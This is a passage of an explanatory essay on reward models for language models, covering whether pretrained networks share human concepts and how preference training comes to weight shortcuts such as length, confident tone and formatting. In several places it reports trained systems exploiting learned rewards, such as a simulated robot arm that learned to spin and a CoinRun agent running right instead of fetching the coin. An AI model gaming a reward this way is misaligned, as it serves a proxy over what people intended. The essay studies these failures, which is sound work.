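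Models agree less with people when meaning depends on more than the literal words. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how 211 students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang like "This food is gas". GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence correlated with the students' at about 0.75. When the paper instead compared which individual sentences the ratings placed close together or far apart, the correlation fell to about 0.64. Two halves of the student sample agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the students.

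In that study, "representational" refers to patterns in the ratings, since the study did not examine internal activity. Part of the drop may also come from averaging, which removes noise from the first measure but not from the second. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Barnett's kind of evidence, because a model can give reasonable verdicts on average and still relate individual cases to one another differently from people, and a reward model has to get individual cases right. Agreement did not consistently improve with size across three of Google's Gemma models, which have 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. It was higher for sarcasm in the largest model, but for emotional sentences it fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The models come from different generations, so size was not the only difference.

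### Two hypotheses about convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is one of two hypotheses that try to explain why a machine would arrive at human concepts. Wentworth observes that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away. A person waiting for tea needs to know the temperature and amount of water in the kettle, but not the position of every molecule. He hypothesizes that for most physical systems a short summary captures what matters at a distance, that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought, and that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones if they model the same world. If this is right, pretraining on enough data should produce human-like features without anyone having to specify them.

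Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They argue that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are coming to represent the world in the same way. They attribute this convergence to three pressures that grow with scale. A network that has to handle more tasks has fewer workable solutions, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

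The hypotheses differ in a way that matters for rewards. Networks could converge with one another, as Huh and colleagues propose, without converging on the concepts people use. Wentworth also hypothesizes that they converge on those concepts, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The evidence that networks resemble one another is fairly good. Xu and colleagues compared 67 base models and found that those which supplied the right word more than 70% of the time had similar internal structures, while the structures of those below 50% varied more. Models with more parameters and training data tended to be closer in structure to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and closer models did better on other language and reasoning tasks. However, most such models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which could explain some of the resemblance.

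Comparisons between text and images avoid some of that difficulty. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many of them. In one, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a vision model's categories to a language model's words using only the pattern of similarities inside each, with no paired examples. On a small problem with ten categories, they matched up to 100% correctly. A classifier built on the same idea labelled 51.1% of a standard set of photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Other results in the review are much weaker. When language models were compared with brain recordings of people listening to stories, the average correlation was below 0.1 even for the better model.

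Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure exists but reject the idea that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. It could come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions of life on Earth, since people produced or selected all the data. This objection is less serious for reward learning, because a developer would want the structure that networks absorb from human data, whether or not it is fundamental. It would matter more in situations that no person has described, where human data offer little guidance.

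The tests against human judgements fit the Platonic hypothesis less well. The vision models stopped improving as their datasets grew, and GPT-5.4 trails smaller models, which we would not expect if scale pushed networks towards human concepts. One explanation is that models already score near the ceiling on most of these tests, which leaves little room for size to help. That fits Linhardt and colleagues' word triplets but not the figurative sentences, where models were still far from the ceiling.

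Networks may also converge on concepts slightly different from the ones people use. Text-only models appear to share the same gaps in how they represent colour and texture, and training on more text could make them more similar without closing those gaps. Agreement among reward models built on similar pretrained networks would then be weak evidence that they score by human-relevant features.

### From lions and banjos to honesty

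A reward model for written answers needs features such as whether a claim is true, whether advice is safe and whether a reply is condescending. None of the tests on common objects includes these evaluative concepts.

The closest evidence comes from emotion words. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis on 213 of them and found much the same pattern, with instruction tuning again the strongest influence and wider layers again associated with better alignment. That is mildly encouraging, since emotion words are abstract and many are positive or negative. But among the objects in the same survey, models agreed with people best on concrete words and typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings. This is less encouraging for words like "fair" and "helpful", which are abstract and ambiguous.

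Wentworth's hypothesis also gives less reason to expect models to learn evaluative features. Temperature is a natural summary of a kettle for anyone who deals with kettles, but it isn't obvious that fairness is a natural summary in the same sense. People draw its boundaries differently, and a learner without human interests might have no use for it. Optimists have a better argument in the amount people have written about such things, but the odd-one-out studies do not test it.

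Even for objects, agreement about similarity is a coarse measure, because high agreement mostly reflects broad categories. Most people would call two brown mushrooms alike and a bicycle the odd one out. A network can match that judgment without representing whether one of the mushrooms is poisonous, which is the feature that matters for a recipe. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a linear readout recovered the most important human dimensions well from most networks and the less important ones progressively worse. Food and animals were recovered well, while sports equipment and royal objects were not. Networks trained on more varied data did much better on the sports dimension, which suggests that broader pretraining can fill some gaps of this kind. An evaluative feature that seldom affects similarity but decides whether an answer is acceptable would need its own test, with a readout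 fitted to that feature and checked on new cases.

A successful readout would not show that the network uses the feature. Xu and colleagues point out that language models do not necessarily use the representations the paper studied when generating ordinary text, and suggest this may explain some of the models' reasoning mistakes. The smallest Qwen model is an example, because its answers were much worse than what could be read from its hidden states. A reward model's scoring layer avoids this failure, but preference training can still make it score by a shortcut.

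## How preference training picks among the features a model has

A pretrained model may represent both whether an answer is correct and how long it is. Preference training sets how much each feature affects the score, using a loss that measures only how well the scores predict people's choices. Training can therefore put a large weight on a shortcut such as length, even when correctness is easy to read from the hidden state.

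### A reward model with two features

Take a set of preference pairs in which one answer is correct and the other wrong, and one is longer than the other. People chose the correct answer in 80% of the pairs and the longer answer in 70%. Assume that the two are independent given the label, meaning that the chosen answer is the longer one 70% of the time whether or not it is correct. A hundred pairs then divide like this:

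| | Chosen answer is longer | Chosen answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is correct | 56 | 24 |
| Chosen answer is wrong | 14 | 6 |

The reward model gives w_c points for being correct and w_l points for being the longer answer. A correct answer that is also longer leads by w_c + w_l, and people chose it in 56 of 62 such pairs. A correct answer that is shorter leads by w_c − w_l, and people chose it in 24 of 38. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these shares:

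w_c + w_l = ln(56/6) = 2.23
w_c − w_l = ln(24/14) = 0.54

The solution is w_c = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and w_l = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. These weights reproduce the shares exactly, so a larger network with the same two features cannot fit the labels any better. More pairs from the same people would only make the estimates of the two weights more precise.

With a weight on length, the predicted probability that a correct short answer beats a wrong long one is 0.63, compared with 0.80 for a reward model that uses only correctness. The correct answer still scores higher in every pair, so accuracy on held-out pairs is 80% with or without that weight.

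Now suppose that a confident tone also agrees with the label in 70% of pairs, independently of the other two features. A correct answer that is both shorter and less confident then scores 0.31 points lower than the wrong answer (1.39 − 0.85 − 0.85), and its probability of being preferred drops to 0.42. Out of 1,000 pairs, 170 are of this kind, and people chose the wrong answer in 98 of them. Because the reward model scores the wrong answer higher in these pairs, its accuracy at predicting the labels rises from 80% to 82.6%.

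Real shortcuts overlap. For example, long answers often sound confident too, so each extra shortcut adds less than it does here. But several weak shortcuts together can still outweigh one strong human-relevant feature, and accuracy can go up when that happens.

### Three reasons why length can predict the label

Length could predict the label for any of three reasons, and the figures of 80% and 70% don't distinguish between them. Scale affects the weight on length differently in each case.

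People may choose longer answers more often only because those answers are more often correct. Suppose people judge only correctness and choose the correct answer 80% of the time, whether it is long or short. If the longer answer is correct in five pairs out of six, they choose it in 70% of pairs (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6). But length does not help predict their choices once the reward model has taken correctness into account, so the best weights are 1.39 for correctness and 0 for length. In a small dataset, chance will still give length some weight. With logistic regression, the typical error in the length weight is about 3.4 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which is 0.34 for 100 pairs and 0.03 for 10,000. More preference data therefore removes the shortcut, provided that some pairs contain a correct answer that is shorter.

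Length may also stand in for correctness when the model represents correctness poorly. If everything else stays the same but the model's reading of which answer is correct is right in only 70% of pairs, length is useful evidence, and the best weights are 0.33 on the reading and 0.78 on length. If the reading is right 95% of the time, the weights are 1.04 and 0.31, and at 99% they are 1.30 and 0.08. Adding more preference pairs does not change these weights, because length does help predict the label. A better representation of correctness reduces the weight on length, as optimists about scale expect.

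Finally, the annotators may reward length itself, like the labellers who prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one. In that case 0.85 accurately measures their taste, and only different labels will reduce it, such as labels from people who have time to check the answers.

| Why length predicts the label | More preference pairs | Better pretrained model | More careful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
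| It accompanies correctness, which the model reads well | Weight falls towards 0 | Little further effect | Little further effect |
| It stands in for correctness, which the model reads badly | Weight settles above 0 | Weight falls | Weight does not fall |
| Annotators reward it | Weight settles at 0.85 | No effect | Weight falls |

A developer can narrow down the reason by looking at the pairs in which the correct answer is shorter. If people chose the correct answer in 80% of those pairs, length merely accompanies correctness. If they chose it in 63%, as in the first example, they were responding to length or to something that comes with it, such as completeness. Completeness is arguably human-relevant, and a model that represented it well would not need to use length in its place. Real datasets probably mix all three reasons, in proportions that nobody has measured.

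In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with any number of features. They assume that people's preferences depend only on "core" features, and they call the rest spurious. Drawing on their earlier theory, they report that a trained model can rely on spurious features even with unlimited preference data. This can happen because a spurious feature differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or because it correlates with a core feature and picks up some of its predictive power. Both the average difference and the correlation come from the distribution of pairs, so more pairs from the same distribution do not remove them.

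More data does help, however, when length merely accompanies correctness, because the two mechanisms then cancel. If each pair counts as +1 when the chosen answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, length has an average lead of 0.4. Correctness has an average lead of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.67 with length. Multiplying these also gives 0.4, which leaves nothing for length to explain. The cancellation is exact only if the reward model can weigh correctness just as people do. This is a strong condition, so the case where more data helps is probably less common than it looks.

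### Wrong features without biased annotators

Tien and colleagues ran a cleaner test with simulated robots, taking preference labels from a known reward instead of from annotators who might favour a shortcut. The learned reward models predicted at least 92% of held-out preferences, but policies trained on them did badly in all three tasks. The reaching arm learned to spin. The feeding robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% with the true reward, and the scratching robot succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97%.

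Causal confusion means relying on features that correlate with the cause of a label but are not the cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the version that occurs in reward learning "reward confusion". It gives a related example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent trained on it can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

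In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the arm's effort, but the reward network also received joint angles and velocities. Performance fell almost linearly as more of these irrelevant inputs were left in, and it improved drastically when all of them were removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

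Training on 52,326 preference pairs, the study's largest training set, did not remove the weight on velocity. The set probably contained far less variety than the number of pairs suggests, because 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 movements can form, just as the 1,770 test pairs are all the pairs among 60 movements. The network also had to compute the relevant quantities from its raw inputs, whereas joint velocity was available directly, so velocity may have stood in for features that the network computed badly.

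Their tests with noisy labels are evidence on whether label errors average out. They simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator: one who chooses at random with the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula, one who pays less attention to the early part of a movement, one who skips a pair when both movements are poor, and one who gives the wrong label 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The training formula assumes exactly the first kind of noise, so in theory its effect should average out as data grow, but it did not with the amounts of data they used.

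Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the movements in the training data, but farther from it on the movements that the policy went on to produce. Because these networks had no pretraining, the results show only what preference labels alone can fail to determine.

### Why easily extracted features get more weight

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) begins with a well-known case in which a network represented a feature but didn't use it. A version of BERT, an early pretrained language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It labeled "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet a simple readout could recover who did what to whom from BERT's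 hidden states with more than 90% accuracy. In the training data, 90% of the examples with such word overlap had the label that this shortcut predicts, and the other 10% contradicted it.

A simplified calculation shows why training might favour the shortcut. Suppose training adjusts only the last layer of a reward model, starting from zero. A feature's weight in the score is w = a · u, where a is how strongly the feature shows up in the hidden state and u is its weight in the last layer. Each training step changes u in proportion to a, so it changes w in proportion to a². If length shows up three times as strongly as correctness and both predict the labels equally well, the weight on length grows nine times as fast. With the figures of 80% for correctness and 70% for length, correctness is the better predictor, but the weight on length still starts out growing six times as fast.

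If training continues for long enough on pairs in which the two features disagree, the weights still settle at 1.39 and 0.85, but most developers stop after one pass over the data. If the two features always agree, training never corrects the imbalance, and length keeps 90% of the total weight.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether pretraining changes which feature a model prefers. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes from examples that two rules fitted equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither. To see which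 rule the model had learned, they tested it on sentences in which the two rules conflicted. They built 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features, such as the length of the sentence or whether it was in title case.

Almost all the models, even those with little pretraining, could learn either kind of rule when the examples left no ambiguity, so the features were available early. But when the examples fitted both rules, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the linguistic feature with some regularity, and it still chose the surface feature much of the time.

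The researchers also replaced a small share of the training examples with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on more data needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule. Those pretrained on a billion words switched when the examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. The smaller datasets were also used to pretrain smaller models, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of pretraining data from the effect of model size.

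The models relied much more on title case than on the linguistic features, but they relied little on sentence length. If the same is true of reward models, the weight they put on length may come more from annotators' preferences, or from qualities that length correlates with, than from how easy length is to extract. However, the test sentences were all short, and chatbot answers vary much more in length.

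Lovering and co-authors found a way to predict which feature a model will use. To measure how easily a classifier can extract a feature, they counted the bits needed to transmit its values to someone who already has the model's representation. The count is low if a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. In their first experiment, a small network learned to classify sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the right feature was whether it contained a 1, which is just as easy to extract, the network ignored the shortcut once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. With a right feature that was harder to extract, whether the first number equalled the last, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

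The same pattern appeared in pretrained language models that learned to recognise grammatical sentences. Across 20 pairs of features, the easier the right feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed (a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for Google's T5). When the right feature was easier to extract, T5 used it even though the training data never separated it from the shortcut. The paper notes that these results do not establish that models use a feature because it is easy to extract.

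Both studies date from 2020 and 2021 and concern grammar, not preferences, but later work suggests the bias is more general. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the question to reinforcement learning and reports the bias in its title. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar results in vision, including Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 finding that some networks relied on a less predictive feature because it had a simpler relationship to the label. It also describes an experiment in which researchers made the textured background of images fainter, and pretrained models increasingly classified the images by shape. The calculation with a² would predict this shift, because the fainter background weakens the shortcut in the input.

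These results make the case for scale more plausible, but also more conditional. A larger pretrained model probably makes truth and safety easier to extract, but it may do the same for flattery and a confident tone. The outcome depends on how easy truth and safety are to extract relative to these shortcuts, and no one has yet tracked this ratio for evaluative features as models grow. Probing a trained model for shortcuts could also mislead. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) finds that balancing the training data does not remove some spurious features from the representation, because they combine with other features to determine the label. Length is probably like this in a reward model. A good reward model has to represent length because a long answer suits an essay request but not a yes-or-no question, so finding length in the hidden state would not show that the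 model misuses it.

Preference training can also make a feature easier to extract, because it usually adjusts the whole network. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this adds by comparing two reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. For one, they froze Gemma and trained a separate scoring network of fewer than 600,000 parameters on its hidden states. For the other, they fine-tuned Gemma as well. A stronger reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers added errors at rates from about 5% to 45%.

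When labels were few or poor, the frozen model did as well as the fine-tuned one or better. It also matched the fine-tuned model at judging harmlessness, but the fine-tuned model pulled ahead at judging helpfulness as labels became more numerous and accurate. The frozen model's hidden states already seem to contain most of the features needed to judge harmlessness, while judging helpfulness seems to benefit from new or sharper features. But success was measured by agreement with another reward model, so the fine-tuned model's gains could come partly from better use of that model's shortcuts.

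### Values that come from the pretrained model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained model still affects a reward model's scores after preference training. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers used reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. If that training alone determined the scores, the two models would agree wherever the data gave enough evidence.

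To test whether this was part of a broader pattern, the researchers took ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words by whether they concern agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability") or communion (relationships with others, as in "love", "family" and "friendship"). They wrote 54 variations of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and ranked the words by the score each model gave them.

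For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply favoured certain words would not show this reversal, because it would rank them highly for both kinds of question. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers to the positive questions included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

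A second dictionary, of words for moral concerns, gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when the models were asked for the worst thing, so these results could reflect which words the models favour in general rather than what they value.

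The differences were present before preference training. The researchers compared the probabilities that the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave 82 of the words as answers, and found the same split between agency and communion. But this comparison doesn't show whether preference data could overcome the split. The ten public reward models also differed in their training data and methods, as well as in their pretrained models.

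They therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models, using the same settings, data and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another. On the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" higher. About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the remaining gap stopped closing.

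The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. The researchers estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model had not narrowed after 106,000 pairs. The gap was also large between two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that had been trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too.

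Christian and co-authors conclude that preference training cannot readily override these biases. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because ordinary training on enough pairs did reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. They also trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original network fixed. Full fine-tuning might have moved the models further.

It is also unclear which of these reward models is wrong, because people disagree about whether freedom matters more than love. The gap therefore doesn't fit any of the three explanations for the weight on length. It is probably closer to a feature that has the same value in both responses and so drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Few pairs in an ordinary preference dataset depend on the choice between agency and communion, so the labels provide little information about how to weigh them, and the pretrained model's existing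 weighting persists. If so, more data will help only when some of the added pairs bear on the feature, and pretraining would supply the reward model's default values on the many questions its preference data don't cover.

A larger pretrained model does not appear to make these defaults more alike. The researchers compared Llama and Gemma language models directly, using a score that is positive for words that the Llama model makes more probable:

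score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

p is the word's probability in the Gemma model and q its probability in the Llama model. The average of the two probabilities keeps words that neither model would ever produce from dominating the result. Across all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The gap widened as the Gemma model grew and, with one exception, as the Llama model grew. With Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored 0.50 against the smallest Gemma model, then 0.83 and 1.29 against the larger ones.

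This goes against a simple version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that larger models will come to agree. But the trend comes from the language models' own probabilities for a single question, not from trained reward models of increasing size. The gap would also widen if a larger model only put more probability on its top one-word answer. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so they do not show whether preference training closes the gap more or less easily in larger models.

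## What larger models and more preference data do to shortcuts

More preference pairs should help when length merely accompanies correctness, and a better pretrained model should help when length is a proxy for correctness. Neither should help when annotators reward length itself. To find out which case applies to real reward models, researchers have to vary model size and the number of pairs separately and measure how strongly the scores correlate with length. A team from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University did this with votes from internet forums.

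### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built preference pairs from question-and-answer sites where readers vote replies up or down. Each pair had the question as its prompt and two replies with different net votes, and the reply with the higher total was labelled as preferred. A reply the asker had accepted got one extra vote. In trials with 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, Stack Exchange gave the best results on every benchmark, so the researchers collected about 15 million pairs there. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and one pass over the data. This is a cleaner test of size than most because the models come from one family and share their preference data.

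The researchers then measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds. Three of the sets are adversarial and pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a factual error, wanders off topic or leaves something out. The loss on these sets fell as a power law for all three model sizes, so each doubling of the training pairs cut it by roughly the same percentage. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may score superficially good answers too highly partly because they were trained on too little data.

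Six tests in coding, mathematics, science and instruction following have answers that a program or an answer key can check. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on short programming problems and instruction following, but got worse on harder tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. A model seems to learn little from more votes on answers if it cannot tell which ones are right.

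The three subjective tests use choices made by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, by trained annotators (a dataset called HelpSteer2) and by GPT-4. Here the loss soon stopped falling, or rose, and the 7-billion and 72-billion models hardly differed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the test labels favour long, heavily formatted answers and that their models favoured them less as training went on. They checked this by fitting a corrected score for each test:

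R = αD + β · Z

D is the difference between the reward model's two scores, Z lists the differences in length, headings, bullet lists and bold text, and α and β are weights fitted to the test labels. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the tests labelled by humans, but not quite on those labelled by GPT-4. The correction made little difference for the trained annotators and a large one for the other two groups. Even with the correction, more training pairs did not lower the loss, and the researchers do not explain why.

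Scale may have made models worse at distinguishing harmless questions about alarming topics from harmful requests. Some safety tests include questions that only look dangerous, such as one about weapons in a video game. Late in training, the loss on these questions rose, while the models stayed good at recognising requests that really were harmful. On another safety test, which mixes both kinds of question, the loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. An alarming topic usually does indicate a harmful request, so the largest model may have learned this shortcut more thoroughly.

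### How closely the scores follow length

To measure reliance on style, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose a reward model compares answers A and B in 100 pairs, where the order of the two is random:

| | A is longer | B is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores A higher | 40 | 20 |
| Model scores B higher | 10 | 30 |

Phi is the product of the two counts where score and length agree, minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

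φ = (40 × 30 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 40 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 = 0.41

Phi would be 1 for a model that always scored the longer answer higher and 0 for a model whose scores were unrelated to length. This model scores the longer answer higher in 70 pairs. The same calculation with the human labels in place of the model's choices gives the labels' correlation with length.

On forum pairs held out of training, the models' correlation with answer length tended to fall with more training pairs and larger models. Their correlation with the amount of markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, was weaker from the start and also tended to fall. The largest model also picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter model when choosing the best of 256. Yet both correlations stayed above those of the human labels, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models over-rely on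 style.

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because a reward model can have a higher phi than its labels without using length at all. The annotators described earlier judge only correctness and end up choosing the longer answer in 70% of pairs, which gives their labels a phi of 0.40. A reward model that recognised correctness perfectly and ignored length would score the longer answer higher in 83% of pairs, because the longer answer is correct that often, and its phi would be 0.67. Its phi is higher only because it doesn't make the annotators' random mistakes. The fall in phi with scale is better evidence, since a model that judged by length alone would start at 1 and come down as it learned to recognise quality.

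Phi can also reveal a faulty test. Among the programming pairs from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the correlation between correctness and greater length was −0.62. A reward model could have scored well on these pairs by favouring short answers, so the researchers removed them.

### The easy majority and the slow exceptions

Wang and colleagues split the held-out forum pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% where people preferred the longer reply and only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

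A model that scored by length alone would be right in 100% of pairs where the preferred reply is longer and 0% where it is shorter, so even the early model used something else as well. To see how the accuracy gap affects phi, suppose the preferred reply is longer in 60 of 100 pairs. The early model scores the longer reply higher in 49 of those 60 and, wrongly, in 17 of the other 40. It therefore favors the longer reply in 66 pairs, which gives a phi of about 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the labels. Phi would fall to 0.20 if the model's accuracy on pairs where the shorter reply is preferred rose to 73%.

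Chance can't explain such slow learning. If length were only correlated with a quality that the model already detected well, 10,000 pairs should remove nearly all the weight on length. These models processed that many pairs in a single training step, yet accuracy on the shorter replies was still rising after millions of pairs.

Length as a proxy for quality fits better. A larger model probably starts with a better representation of quality, and because training adjusts the whole network, more preference pairs can improve that representation, which they could not do if it were fixed. The order of learning also matches the earlier calculation, in which the feature represented more strongly in the hidden state gains weight first. The network learns to use length within a few steps, then spends most of its training on the pairs where length doesn't predict the preference.

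Some of the remaining weight may come from the voters' taste, and no amount of scaling would remove that part. Wang and colleagues note that longer forum replies usually took more effort and may well be better, so part of this taste is reasonable. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an attempt to remove it by balancing the lengths in a preference dataset. The correlation between reward and length fell, but so did accuracy, and failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. Votes alone can't separate taste from quality, because they don't record which reply was correct.

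### Size alone

The same project contains a second comparison of sizes. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion and 72-billion models on three existing preference datasets, once starting from the ordinary language model and once from the model they had already trained on forum votes. One test asks the reward model to choose between a chat answer and a version with a factual error inserted. Its accuracy, without any correction for style, was:

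| Preference data | 7B | 7B, forum votes first | 72B | 72B, forum votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 52% | 65% | 78% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 57% | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 57% | 67% | 77% | 76% |

The small models did little better than guessing, even with 800,000 pairs. Making the model ten times larger added 14 to 26 percentage points, and training on forum votes first added 9 to 13 points to the small model and nothing to the large one. The unrounded percentages are consistent with a test set of 258 pairs, where a difference of three or four points could be chance, but these gains are larger.

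After the correction for length and formatting, the 7-billion-parameter models that started from the ordinary language model reached 78 to 82%, close to the 80 to 86% of the 72-billion-parameter ones. But the correction is fitted to the labels of the test itself, so if the versions with errors tend to share a style, it gains accuracy without any help from the reward model. The scores are therefore not clear evidence that the small models could detect the errors all along but underused that ability because of style.

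RM-Bench, the benchmark from which this test comes, also has versions in which style works deliberately against the correct answer. In its "normal" pairs the two answers have matching style, and in its "hard" pairs the wrong answer has the more impressive one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report results for many open reward models on it, including their own:

| Reward model | Training pairs | Normal | Hard |
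|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 80,000 | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 80,000 | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million, curated | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 26 million, curated | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 26 million, curated | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million, curated | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 26 million, curated | 79.9% | 57.8% |
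| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 26 million, curated | 84.1% | 67.8% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million, curated | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows come close to a controlled comparison of model size. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the 70-billion model's training data derive from the same 80,000 pairs as the smaller model's, with an added weight from GPT-4o for how much better the preferred answer is. The larger model has nearly nine times the parameters and scores about five points higher on the hard pairs, but the gap between its normal and hard scores is just as wide. A 27-billion Gemma model that Skywork trained on the same kind of data, using the recipe in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), scored only 42.1% on the hard pairs, but it differs in model family as well as size. The InternLM2 reward models, which share a set of 2.4 million pairs, also improved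 modestly with size. Their average RM-Bench score rose from 66.2% at 1.8 billion parameters to 72.1% at 20 billion.

Size helped much more on the curated pairs. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy on hard pairs rose by 15 points and the gap to normal pairs narrowed from 23 points to 16. We would expect this from the three explanations for length if the 80,000 pairs reward style and the curated ones mostly don't. A larger model can learn to judge quality better instead of relying on a shortcut, but training doesn't push it to do so when the labels reward the shortcut.

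A 2026 experiment that holds the source of the labels fixed unfortunately can't settle this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a single 70-billion reward model, which also served as the gold reward. They found that the improvement in gold reward grows roughly as

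√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of pairs and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point. When the pairs are the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 of them raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. The law held for all three sizes. But if the 70-billion model rewards length, a small model that copies this habit counts as a success, so the results say nothing about shortcuts.

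### Bigger models or better labels

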